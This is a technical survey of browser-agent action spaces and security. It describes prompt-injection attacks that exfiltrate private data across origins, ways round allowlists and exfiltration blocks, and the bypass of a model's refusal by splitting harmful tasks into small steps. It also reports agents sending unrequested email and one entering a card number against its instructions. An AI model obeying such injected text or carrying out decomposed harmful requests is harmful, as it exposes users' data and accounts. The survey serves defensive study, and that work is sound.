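Browser agents differ in how much they can tell the user when they stop. BrowserGym has `report_infeasible` for tasks that can't be done and `send_msg_to_user` for messages. Lee and colleagues' agent uses its `exit` tool for both answers and status messages. The agent in *LoWAgent* uses `stop` for everything, and the correct answer to an impossible task is "N/A". A separate command for infeasible tasks seems better for an operator, since software can count those tasks without interpreting free text.

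A stop command depends on the model judging its own work correctly, which models often failed to do in the StressWeb tests. An agent can also give up too soon.

Asking is the hardest of these to evaluate because most benchmarks have no user to answer. In one group of WebArena tasks, the agent must draft an email to a shop owner requesting a coupon. The instructions don't say whether to send it, but the scoring program accepts only an unsent draft. According to Yang and colleagues, every capable agent they tried sent the email unless the prompt told it not to. A person with the same instructions might well have asked first, but an agent would get no credit for asking.

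Pass-or-fail scoring creates a similar problem for stopping. In *LoWAgent*, an agent that reports "N/A" on a task that can be done scores zero, the same as one that buys the wrong ticket, even though the wrong ticket costs the user money and the "N/A" is only a minor annoyance. A developer who chooses actions by benchmark score alone would therefore have little reason to include a command for asking the user, and might even remove one because agents that use it finish fewer tasks.

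### When fewer actions help

Removing a command is most likely to help if the model often misuses it and another command can do the same job. `goto` is a good candidate when the task starts on the right site and links lead everywhere the agent needs to go. The benefit is probably larger for small models. Removing a command the agent never uses shortens the prompt slightly and may do nothing else.

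A removal makes tasks impossible when no other command can produce the effect:

| Missing ability | Still works | Stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Menus that open on a click | Menus that open only under the mouse pointer |
| Scrolling | Pages that fit into the prompt | Lists that load more items only when someone scrolls |
| Switching tabs | Tasks on one page at a time | A login or payment step that opens in a second tab |
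| Opening an address | Tasks that start on the right site | A private link that the user has pasted into the request |
| Typing without submitting | Simple forms | Forms whose later options depend on an earlier answer |

An average score can hide these losses. Only 48 of WebArena's 812 tasks involve several sites, and the original agent completed eight of them. AgentOccam, which has no tab commands, completed seven, although it improved on every other category. Even if it had failed all 48, its overall score would have dropped by less than one percentage point, but it would have been useless to someone who needs to copy orders from one website to another.

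Developers can vary the list of commands by task. AgentOccam offers `go_home` only when a task involves several sites, and an executor could offer tab commands only when a second tab is open. The model then has fewer irrelevant commands to misuse. But the software has to predict which commands a task will need, and if it leaves one out, the agent needs some way to report the omission.

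## What a hijacked or misused agent can do

A successful prompt injection lets an attacker choose the agent's commands. The attacker can do only what the agent can do, but the commands run in the user's browser, often with the user's logins. On the checkout page, a hijacked agent with only `click` and `fill` could change the delivery address and order ten kettles. If the agent can also read the user's webmail and send text to other sites, the same injection could expose years of private email.

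The damage a hijacked or misused agent can do depends on how its powers combine. To steal data, an agent usually needs to be able to both read private data and send it out. An agent that can post anywhere can still do harm through its posts, even if it has seen no private data.

### How reading and acting combine

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes the security company's attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Its threat model has four trust zones:

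- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, mainly the model itself when another company runs it
- browsing origins, meaning the sites the user visits, each with its own private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' pages and files

Each tool the agent has can move data from one zone to another. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes, shown here with examples from the kettle shop:

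| Class | Movement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted data enters the chat context | The agent reads a hostile review |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent opens the user's order history |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Data from the chat context changes something on a site | The agent replaces the delivery address |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent opens an address that contains the order history |

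INJECTION alone was enough to make an agent state false history or recommend a company that doesn't exist. Adding CTX_OUT let the researchers extract the chat's contents, and adding CTX_IN too let them fetch private data from a site where the user was logged in and send it elsewhere. In a variation, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalized results and leaked it.

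In a less obvious attack, which uses INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN, a malicious page got the agent to open a login link for an account the attacker controlled. Nothing leaked at that moment, but a user who didn't notice the account switch might later enter private information into the attacker's account.

An attack can happen within a single website. The researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. If the agent could type on the page, it could leak them through Instagram's own chat. Any site that mixes strangers' text with private data has this problem, so confining an agent to one site offers only partial protection.

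Blocking the obvious ways to send data out also left other ways open. The researchers extracted data through ordinary searches containing rare terms, which the owner of a matching page can monitor. They also had the agent try to open nonexistent addresses under an approved domain, with the data written into the addresses. No page loaded, but the computer first had to look up each address, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the data.

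These attacks show what is possible in the products tested, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

### Seven browsers in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined how far browsers already allow such combinations. They tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 on websites they had built. One page stated that Alice likes cats and contained a frame from another origin stating that she likes horses. If an agent included horses when asked which animals Alice likes, it had read the frame. They counted one success as a yes and repeated failed attempts at least three times in fresh chats.

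They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages. "Masked" text appears on the page as dots, as in a password field.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads what the user has typed | Types when the user asks | Injects JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes, except masked text | After permission to enter Agent Mode | No |
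| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, including masked text, if logged in | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, except masked text | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, including masked text | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except masked text | Yes, except passwords | No |

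All the agents read pages as the logged-in user saw them, including text further down the page. Claude for Chrome and both modes of Atlas also read hidden elements, so they could pick up instructions that the user could not see.

The columns have to be read together, because stealing data takes both a way to read it and a way to send it out. Edge's agent was the only one that freely read tabs from different origins, but it couldn't type into a page, so an attacker would need another way to get the data out. Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read a second tab, but it could read an embedded frame and type, which was enough to steal data.

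In that attack, the researchers' page contained a form and a frame from another origin. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas read both the page and the frame. It then followed an instruction on the page to enter the summary into the form, which submitted automatically and sent the frame's contents to the attacker's server. Atlas didn't have to press a submit button, so requiring the user's approval for such clicks wouldn't have helped.

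The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame stealing from the page around it. This is probably more dangerous on the real web, because many ordinary pages contain third-party advertisements. A hostile advertisement on the checkout page could try to obtain the delivery address. Stealing from a framed site is harder because banks and similar sites often refuse to load inside other sites' frames, and browsers restrict the cookies that would log the user in there.

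Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Their result is strong evidence that the agent could perform the actions needed for the theft, but weaker evidence of how easily a stranger's page could take control of it during normal use.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, since they could read a frame from another origin and type into the page. The researchers didn't find an injection that worked on these agents, but they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. An attacker with a working injection could also make all three submit a form on another site in the user's name, which the researchers call cross-origin action forgery.

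Claude for Chrome's use of JavaScript makes that kind of forgery more dangerous. The extension had permission to access every site, so it could run a script even inside a frame from another origin. In one demonstration, instructions in an embedded frame led it to alter the surrounding page, which came from a different origin. The user had to confirm first, even though the researchers had turned on the setting that lets the agent act without asking.

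Chat memory creates a risk even without an injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine what they had read on different sites in earlier chats. If the agent once summarized a fake bank page, it might later give the user the scammer's phone number as the bank's. The agent can cause this harm without clicking or typing, because the user makes the call.

### Cannot or will not

The table records what each agent did, but it doesn't show whether the others were unable to do it or declined. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stress this difference because a model that declines may later comply with a better-written injection.

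Firefox is the clearest case of an agent that cannot reveal the text of a frame inside the page. When the user presses a button, the browser writes a visible prompt that contains the outer page's text but not the frame's. Nothing written on the page can make the model reveal text that isn't in its prompt.

By contrast, when a user told the agents to do whatever a test page instructed, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini in Auto Browse refused, even though all three could type. One of them cited security protocols against following instructions in web content. Atlas in Agent Mode followed the page's instructions. For the three that refused, the user's safety depended on the model's judgement.

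Some cases remain uncertain. Copilot replied that it could not control elements on a site, but a model's description of its own abilities can be wrong. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included frame contents in early trials, but later it never did. The researchers suspect that the model was declining to include the text, not that the browser was withholding it.

These results describe early 2026. Gemini gained the ability to type during the study, so some entries in the table may well be out of date. Google had announced its filter for irrelevant frames in December 2025, but Gemini still read the test frames, perhaps because the user was asking about the page.

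In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, published in June, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agentic browsers still frequently violated the policy, both under attack and in ordinary use. Users may want some of the violations in ordinary use, such as when the agent copies an address from an email into a shop's website, so the browser needs some way to tell these transfers from theft. In a public FAQ last updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned against using Claude for Chrome because it can inject JavaScript, and rated Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer.

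### How often attacks succeed

Two benchmarks report attack rates for agents with different action spaces. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) placed hostile text on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It tested six models on all 630 combinations of 18 ordinary tasks and 35 injections. *ANGLER* (October 2026) ran 100 attacks on each of nine sites for each of eight models, and used the results of earlier attacks to improve later ones.

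| | Korgul and colleagues | *ANGLER* |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | 18 commands, including tabs, any web address and file upload | 10 commands, with no tab control and no way to leave the site |
| Source of the attack | Text on the page | Text on the page or added to the user's request |
| What counts as success | One click on a hostile button or link | The attacker's goal still achieved when the agent stops |
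| Average success | 25% | 20.36% |
| Lowest and highest model | GPT-5, 13%; DeepSeek-R1, 43% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 9.7%; GPT-4o, 41.2% |

The models, sites, attacks and definitions of success all differ, and one click is a much easier goal than a lasting change to an account. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the smaller action space prevented about five attacks in a hundred.

Korgul and colleagues count a single click as a successful attack because it takes the agent to a site where the attacker controls everything it reads next. The attack's presentation also affected how often it succeeded. In a controlled comparison using one email task, hostile buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of attempts and hostile links in 6% to 9%, although the agent uses the same `click` command for both. Lightly rewording the attack to match the user's task raised successes on a calendar task from 7 to 39 out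 of 210.

An agent can also have a low attack rate because it is bad at completing tasks in general. LLaMA 4 Maverick followed 17% of the injections, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks.

In *ANGLER*, attacks added to the user's own request succeeded 31.5% of the time, while the four kinds of attack on the page averaged between 13.9% and 17.8%. Newer models resisted the page attacks well. No kind succeeded more than 0.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol or 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but roughly a third of the attacks in the user's request still worked on each. A user could expose an agent to such an attack by pasting in a prompt from a stranger, but a hostile web page can't normally edit the request.

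An agent with ten commands on a single site could still do a lot of harm. The attackers' 326 goals included 55 transactions, 51 changes to account settings and 70 cases of publishing content, and about a third of the goals needed six actions or fewer. Even unsuccessful attacks disrupted the agents' ordinary tasks. Across all models, agents completed 61.9% of these tasks without an attack and 44.4% with one.

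None of these figures isolates the effect of the action space. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, running the same seven models in six open-source harnesses. A harness is all the software around the model, including its prompts, page reader, planner and executor. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of the attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.89%, counting only attacks that the agent was capable of completing.

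So the software around a model matters a great deal, but this comparison changes all of it at once. The researchers also separately changed prompts, page filtering and what the planner received, but they didn't add or remove commands. One of these changes, giving Agent-E's planner the user's original request, raised the share of the remaining web attacks that it stopped at the planning stage from 19.35% to 43.59%.

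No published experiment seems to vary only the action space while holding the model and the rest of the harness fixed. A useful one would run the same attacks with and without `goto`, tab commands and JavaScript, and measure how often the agent is hijacked and what the attacker achieves. Removing commands might barely change how often the agent is hijacked, since it can still click a hostile button. It should limit what the attacker achieves whenever the attacker's goal requires a removed command and no remaining command can replace it.

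### Harm without an obvious attack

Wu and colleagues' tests of deceptive pages also included pages with no hostile instructions. In one, a form for choosing a course had an unexplained field for a credit card number, which an agent could treat as part of the task and fill in. Browser-use, working from text, took the unsafe action in 41.27% of such cases, compared with 36.30% when the page contained explicitly deceptive text. The researchers think suspicious wording sometimes alerts the model.

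An agent can leak a card number with a single command. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of deceptive pages, counts the number as disclosed once a `fill` action containing it appears in the log.

A model can become less cautious as it retries a task. In one case that Wu and colleagues inspected, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a card number at the end. The agent left the field empty and submitted the form, but it didn't recognize that the submission had worked, so it kept starting again. It first judged the field unsafe, later dismissed it as irrelevant, and eventually decided that the task required it and entered the number. Its prompt included instructions not to give out sensitive information the whole time.

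*ScamWorld* (2026) examines what happens when an honest user sends an agent to a fraudulent site. If the agent follows the site's steps, it may accept harmful terms. Because the agent is doing roughly what the user asked, a check that compares its actions with the request might not detect the problem.

### When the user is the attacker

When a user deliberately misuses an agent, they ask it directly to do harm and supply the accounts it uses. Defences against prompt injection don't apply because nobody is tricking the agent into ignoring its user.

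Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, gave agents 250 harmful tasks on copies of a forum, a shop, the shop's management system and a code-hosting site. The tasks covered misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias, and each had a harmless counterpart that needed similar skills. In a further test, the agent started partway through the harmful task, with a request that covered only the remaining steps. These are the shares that passed the automatic checks, with the hand-written and model-assisted tasks combined:

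| Model | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks | Harmful tasks started partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 24.4% | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.2% | 7.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 14.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8.4% | 11.2% | 22.8% |

The abstract gives a higher figure for GPT-4o on harmful tasks, 34.7%, which probably comes from a language model that graded the recordings. The agents are old and fairly weak, and they often failed because they got stuck rather than because they refused. Some tasks involve threats, while less serious ones only require finding the price range of illegal goods in a fictional shop.

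Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, but a person took 49 tasks it had refused and gave it each one again as a series of small steps, such as opening a page or pressing a button. Few of the steps looked harmful on their own, and the model completed all 49 tasks, after 1.26 attempts on average.

The action space also affects how a model can refuse. In Tur and colleagues' logs, a model sometimes wrote its refusal as ordinary text, and the software returned an error saying the action was missing. Claude then refused again using `send_msg_to_user`, and GPT-4o refused another request with `report_infeasible`. Without such commands, the software would treat every refusal as a formatting error and prompt the model again, giving it another chance to comply.

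Newer models refuse much more reliably. Wu and colleagues tested 160 malicious requests, some of which used role play or claimed special authority to get round the model's training. Averaged over the six harnesses, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3.25% of the requests it was capable of completing and GPT-5.2 carried out 5.52%, compared with 32.15% for GPT-4o. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B carried out 57.94%.

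Averages also varied by harness, from 8.48% in Agent-E to 43.49% in Skyvern 2.0. But a person who intends harm can choose both the model and the harness, so the setups that refuse most often mainly restrict people who use commercial services. *ScamWorld* also cites research showing that models may carry out requests as browser agents that they refuse in conversation, so refusals in chat are weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

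### Why clicking and typing are enough

Websites already provide buttons and forms for publishing, selling and sending messages, and an agent that can use them for honest purposes can use them for dishonest ones. The paired tasks in Tur and colleagues' benchmark make this easy to see. In one pair, a shop's manager notifies a customer about an order. The harmless and harmful versions would need roughly these commands:

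```
fill("22", "Your order is on its way.")         click("23")
fill("22", "Pay me privately or I'll cancel.")  click("23")
```

The two versions differ only in their free text. Both would still be possible without `goto`, tabs, uploads or JavaScript, but not without typing. Some misuse doesn't need free text. For example, an agent with access to the management system could cancel a customer's order by clicking.

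Four common kinds of misuse need slightly different powers:

| Misuse | What the agent needs | Covered by *SafeArena*? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Typing and clicking in an account that can post or send messages | Yes |
| Fraud | Typing and clicking, for example to list goods or message buyers | Yes |
| Creating false accounts | Typing and clicking, often with access to an inbox for confirmation codes | Not among its listed site actions |
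| Scraping at scale | Moving through pages and reading them | Not among its listed site actions |

The success rates above are therefore weak evidence of how well agents can carry out mass sign-ups or scraping. Many sites try to stop both with puzzles, so an agent may need extra commands, such as the slider-puzzle commands in *RiskWebWorld*. An agent can scrape by clicking "next page" and reading each snapshot, though direct navigation and JavaScript are faster.

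An executor that only converts commands into browser events can't distinguish these uses. In tests by Wu and colleagues, executors that followed fixed rules stopped none of the malicious requests that reached them. Two harnesses used a language model at this stage and stopped roughly a quarter of the remaining malicious requests, perhaps because a model can recognize abusive text when it has to write it out. They stopped fewer than 5% of the remaining attacks from web pages, which by then consisted of ordinary-looking clicks and form entries.

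Large-scale misuse is even harder to detect from a single command. One unwanted message may be a nuisance, but an agent that takes two minutes per message can send 720 a day, and its operator can run many copies. Each message uses the same `fill` and `click`, so any limit on such misuse has to count actions across time and accounts.

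## Limits enforced outside the model

A hijacked model may ask for whatever the attacker wants, so a firm limit has to sit in software that the model can't override. That software can refuse an action at four points:

1. It can leave a command out of the action space.
2. It can read a command's arguments and reject, for example, a `goto` to an unknown site.
3. It can find the element that a command would act on and reject the command if that element is off limits.
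4. It can let the click happen and block the network request that the page then tries to send.

Leaving out a command is the simplest of these limits and often the easiest to get around. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *CELLMATE* that when they blocked browser-use from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

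### A rule about one button

Suppose an operator wants the agent to ask the user before it places an order. How hard this rule is to enforce depends on how the agent gives the command to place the order.

| Command | What the software can learn before running it | Enforcing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `place_order(max_total=40)` | That the agent wants to buy, and its spending limit | Easy |
| `click("16")` | That 16 is a submit button labelled "Place order" | Possible, with gaps |
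| `click(x=984, y=585)` | Which element is at that point, if it is an ordinary element | Hard |
| `evaluate("...")` | The text of the program | Very hard |

When an agent orders through a site function, the rule is one line that names `place_order`. A precondition on a web verb, such as a maximum total, puts a similar check inside the function. Both rely on the function doing what its name suggests.

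With an element index, the software can look up the button's label, but another shop's button might read "Buy now" or "Confirm and pay". The agent could also submit the same form by pressing Enter in the discount-code box, in which case the target is a text box, not a button. A better rule would cover any action that submits the checkout form.

A rule about coordinates makes no sense by itself. Meng and colleagues imagine a policy that lets an agent click only at (246, 1023), and point out that the same position means different things on different pages and screens. The software has to look up the element at that point before it can apply a rule, and this lookup fails if the page draws the button on a canvas.

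Scripts are even harder to restrict, because a script can place an order without naming the order button. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that always blocks commands that run code, on the grounds that software can't determine their effects in advance.

Yet all four commands end with the browser sending an order to the shop's server, so a rule about that request would cover them all.

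### Policies for network requests

Meng and colleagues' CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that checks the requests an agent's browser sends. It needs each website to provide an "agent sitemap", which translates requests into named actions. In the researchers' Amazon example, a request to the address that submits purchases is called `PlaceOrder`. The site's developers, or others the user trusts, write policies for these actions, such as allowing purchases up to a chosen amount.

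When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies the task needs and fills in details such as the spending limit. This model receives only the user's request and the available policies, so hostile text on a page can't affect its choice. The user confirms the selection before the agent starts. A $50 limit on each order would still allow two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count requests.

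Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's enforcement on GitLab, a code-hosting site, with policies that let the agent only read and write issues (reports of bugs or other work). They assumed that an attacker had already taken full control of the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. CELLMATE blocked all 12. In a separate test of 11 page navigations, it added 7.25% to 15% to the running time.

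This is good evidence that the blocking works, but the policies already prohibited all 12 actions, so the result doesn't cover attacks that stay within the policies. For example, if the agent may comment on issues, CELLMATE doesn't check what the comments contain. It also doesn't check WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates.

The policies can also be wrong. Three models from 2025 chose the wrong set of policies for two to eight of 209 tasks, and some of these mistakes gave the agent more power than it needed. On 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, the models got everything right in 26 to 31. The user can correct these mistakes at the confirmation step, but has to notice them first.

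Even a correct spending limit can fail if CELLMATE reads the wrong price. In the Amazon example, it finds the total with a CSS selector that picks the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for gift wrap, the selector might read a smaller amount and let through an order over the limit. Meng and colleagues recommend that sites mark the total with a permanent identifier.

In response to the general objection, the researchers argue that site owners know their own systems, want to protect their customers and can fix a faulty sitemap centrally. Until the owners fix it, the user has no more protection than before. Someone also has to write the sitemaps, and the researchers wrote their 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand.

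### Lists of permitted sites

Most current products offer a list that controls which sites the agent may visit, a cruder limit that needs no help from websites. An allowlist permits only the sites on it, while a blocklist permits every site except those on it. An allowlist is safer because nobody can list every hostile site in advance.

The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different tools. In browser-use, `example.com` matches only that host, and a developer has to write `*.example.com` to include subdomains such as `pay.example.com`, according to Browser Use's *All Parameters*. In the hosted browser service Browserbase, `example.com` includes every subdomain, according to Browserbase's *Allowed domains*. On a shop's site, matching only the exact host might block the agent from the payment page, while including every subdomain might let it reach one where the shop allows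 strangers to publish their own pages.

To speed up lookup, Browser-use stops interpreting patterns such as `*.example.com` once an allowlist or blocklist reaches 100 entries. Adding one more site to a blocklist could therefore disable its patterns and presumably unblock the subdomains they covered. If a site matches both lists, the allowlist takes precedence. Anthropic does the opposite for organizations that use its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, and keeps a blocked site blocked whatever the other settings.

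Redirects can also take an agent to a site that isn't on its allowlist. Glama's copy of the documentation for Playwright MCP, which lets agents control a browser through Playwright, warns that the tool's list of allowed origins doesn't affect redirects and is not a security boundary. Playwright's *Networking and Security* says developers should never use the tool on untrusted pages, because a page could escape the browser and run code on their computer.

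Browserbase checks each move of the main page to a new site, but it doesn't check embedded frames or the page's background requests. A script on an allowed page could therefore send data to an attacker's server without leaving the page.

The code that checks addresses against the allowlist can also have bugs. Versions of browser-use before 0.1.45 misread some web addresses during this check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws.

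A list of domains may also restrict less than its name suggests. In Browser Use's hosted service, a developer can attach domains to a stored password. These limit where the agent may type that password, but the agent can still visit other sites.

### Separate limits for reading and writing

A single list gives one permission for both reading a page and acting on it. Google's Agent Origin Sets design for Chrome separates the two. Parker describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can read, click and type on pages from read-writable ones.

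If the user asks the agent to compare kettle reviews and then buy the best kettle, the agent could have read-only access to the review site and read-write access to the shop. A hostile review might contain an instruction to post the user's address in a comment on the review site. The browser would block the comment, because the agent isn't allowed to type there.

A gating function decides which origins belong in each set. The planning model can propose an origin but can't add it, and the gating function doesn't see page content, so an injection can't reach it directly. A similar check runs when a page redirects to a new origin by itself. This deals with the redirect problem more directly than checking the agent's own commands.

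The gating function still has to determine which sites are relevant to the task. If the task includes emailing the receipt to a friend, the agent might need write access to both the shop and the user's webmail, and a hijacked agent could then move data between them. Google also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to compare each proposed action with the user's goal, based only on a description of the action.

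When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome tracked only the read-writable set. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how much it interfered with real tasks. It published no figures for blocked attacks or interrupted work.

### Asking the user

Claude in Chrome combines permission for each site with extra rules for certain actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before acting, and the user can allow one action or everything on that site. In automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action and blocks it, lets it run or asks the user. In the third mode, Claude skips these approvals and no automatic check runs.

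Some rules apply in all three modes:

| Rule | Actions it covers |
|---|---|
| Claude needs explicit permission | Changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering potentially sensitive information, permanently deleting files or messages |
| Claude may not do it at all | Making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments, handling sensitive card or identity data |

Claude can put a kettle in the basket, but the user has to press "Place order". Chrome's agent is less strict and tries to pause before a purchase, either to get permission or to let the user complete it themselves.

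The rules have changed, and an earlier version of Anthropic's guide prohibited permanent deletion outright. The current pages are inconsistent about entering sensitive data. Anthropic's safety page lists it as prohibited, while the permissions guide allows it with the user's consent.

The guide doesn't explain how the software recognizes a purchase. Claude works largely from screenshots, so recognizing one probably takes some judgement by a model, which can misread an unusual button.

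Anthropic reports that its full set of protections, with Claude Opus 4.8, kept attack success below 0.08% in internal tests that combined known effective techniques. This result doesn't separate the effect of permissions from that of the other protections, and a new technique could succeed more often.

### SOPBench and SOPGuard

An agent that can use two sites can also carry private data from one to the other, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed in their attack on ChatGPT Atlas. Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry data across origins without permission, and SOPGuard, a defence meant to prevent this.

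In SOPBench's main test, the agent first does an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as a bank account. It then visits a page on another site, such as a Reddit thread, that contains a prompt injection meant to extract that data. Wang and colleagues count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. A leak with one wrong digit counts as a success for the defence, so the measure probably understates how often agents leak data.

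The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, mostly artificial pages written by a language model. The researchers ran the open-source agents 100 times on each of the 50 pairs, but had to operate the commercial browsers by hand and did three runs per pair. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs.

BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, leaked at rates from 3% to 100% depending on the pair, when running GPT-5.4 against hand-written attacks. The rate was highest on Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole form.

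A smaller test had no attacker. The page contained a frame from another site, and the user asked the agent to summarize everything and type the summary into the page. BrowserOS copied data from the frame every time, which is unsurprising given the request. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without an attack.

SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent reads an address in the user's webmail and then starts to type it into a shop's checkout form, SOPGuard stops the action because the origins differ, and asks the user to approve or deny it.

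The labels have to stay attached when text is rewritten, since an agent may summarize an email before typing the summary. SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which sources each new piece of text came from, because attaching the label of every site visited would be safe but would produce constant false alarms. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the answers scored at least 0.955 out of 1 on a measure of overlap with labels assigned by people.

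Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, and the violation rate on SOPBench fell to zero. The effects on ordinary work with GPT-5.4 were small:

| Benchmark | Score without SOPGuard | Score with SOPGuard | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 32.8% | 32.4% | 132.4 s | 135.1 s |
| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 22.0% | 21.2% | 55.1 s | 57.2 s |
| REAL | 15.6% | 16.7% | 61.7 s | 63.4 s |
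| Harmless SOPBench tasks | 100% | 100% | 34.4 s | 36.3 s |

Across three models, none of the changes in score was statistically significant, and the extra time ranged from 2.07% to 5.79%.

The zero violations reported for SOPGuard exclude transfers that the user approves, because Wang and colleagues define those as legitimate. The result shows that SOPGuard stops and asks at the right moments in this benchmark, but a real user might click "Approve" during an attack.

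SOPGuard isn't wholly outside the model either, because it relies on the model for some of its labels. An attacker can try to make the model report that stolen text came from the attacker's own page. In a test of 100 cases, these attacks raised the violation rate only slightly, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more effective attacks may be possible.

### Hostile text on a permitted site

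A limit based on origins can't separate a shop's own text from a stranger's review on the same page. If the review leads the agent to order ten kettles, or to post the user's address in a public reply, no data crosses to another origin, so SOPGuard detects no violation.

Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 artificial websites with 56 attacks, nearly half of which stayed within one origin. To test the worst case, they replaced the model's next commands with the attacker's in most attacks, once the hostile instruction had reached the model. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, while none succeeded against their own defence, SPIDES.

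SPIDES needs website owners to mark which parts of a page they vouch for and who may read the private parts. The agent then sees a review as a placeholder:

```
paragraph "Latest review: [var_2]"
```

The agent can ask to read the hidden text. After that, SPIDES treats everything the agent does as possibly influenced by a stranger, and asks the user before any click on a site where the user may have an account. It assumes that any click on such a site could be a purchase and checks whether untrusted text could have influenced it, so it doesn't have to recognize a "Place order" button.

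The same approach helps with legitimate work across sites, which strict separation interrupts. A user might want the agent to collect laptop specifications from several shops and put them in an online notebook. Of the researchers' 56 ordinary tasks, 22 needed to move information between origins. SOPGuard asks the user about such transfers, but if the agent has read no untrusted text, SPIDES allows them without asking.

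SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, but it needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. A user whose agent completes ten tasks a day would have to give about 18 approvals instead of two. The researchers also wrote the benchmark and labelled its sites correctly, whereas a real shop could forget to mark its reviews as untrusted.

### Careless approval and predicted permission

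The security results for SPIDES assume an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one. A real user who has approved 17 harmless requests that day may well approve the 18th without reading it, so more approval prompts could make each one less useful.

One option is to ask the user for approval less often and at better moments. CELLMATE asks its main question before the agent has read any web page, so an attacker can't influence the wording, but the user has to approve a general policy without seeing the actual order. For a purchase, a question at checkout seems more useful because it can show the item, price and address, provided that the software takes those details from the page and not from the agent's description.

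Software can also decide whether to allow some actions, instead of asking the user. Claude's automatic mode, the default in the extension's newer side panel, checks whether an action looks safe. If this mode keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step.

Software could also predict what a particular user would allow. Meng and colleagues cite a project by Wu and others that built a prediction model from patterns in people's permission decisions. They suggest that CELLMATE could enforce such predictions.

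Choosing the right policies for 201 to 207 of 209 tasks shows that a model can usually work out which permissions a task requires. These figures don't measure whether a particular user would grant those permissions, since two users could give the same task and still disagree about whether the agent should see their home address or spend £40 without asking.

A predictor that learns from a user's past permission decisions may learn from careless ones. If a user has always clicked "Allow", the software could infer that the user wants to allow everything. Its mistakes matter much less when the agent reads a public page than when it places an order, so a developer could automate permission for reading and still require the user to approve purchases.

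## What a record of an agent's actions shows

Limits stop only the actions that someone thought to restrict. When an agent causes harm through any other action, the operator (the person or company running it) has to work out what happened from whatever the software recorded.

### Six ways to log one purchase

Suppose a user asked an agent to save the kettle for later, and two days later the kettle arrives in the post. Depending on the action space, the log might contain any one of these lines:

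```
1  click("16")
2  click("#place-order")
3  click("//form/div[3]/button[2]")
4  click(x=984, y=585)
5  evaluate("document.querySelector('form').submit()")
6  place_order(max_total=40)
```

None of them is enough to establish which button the agent pressed.

| Line | Kind of command | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
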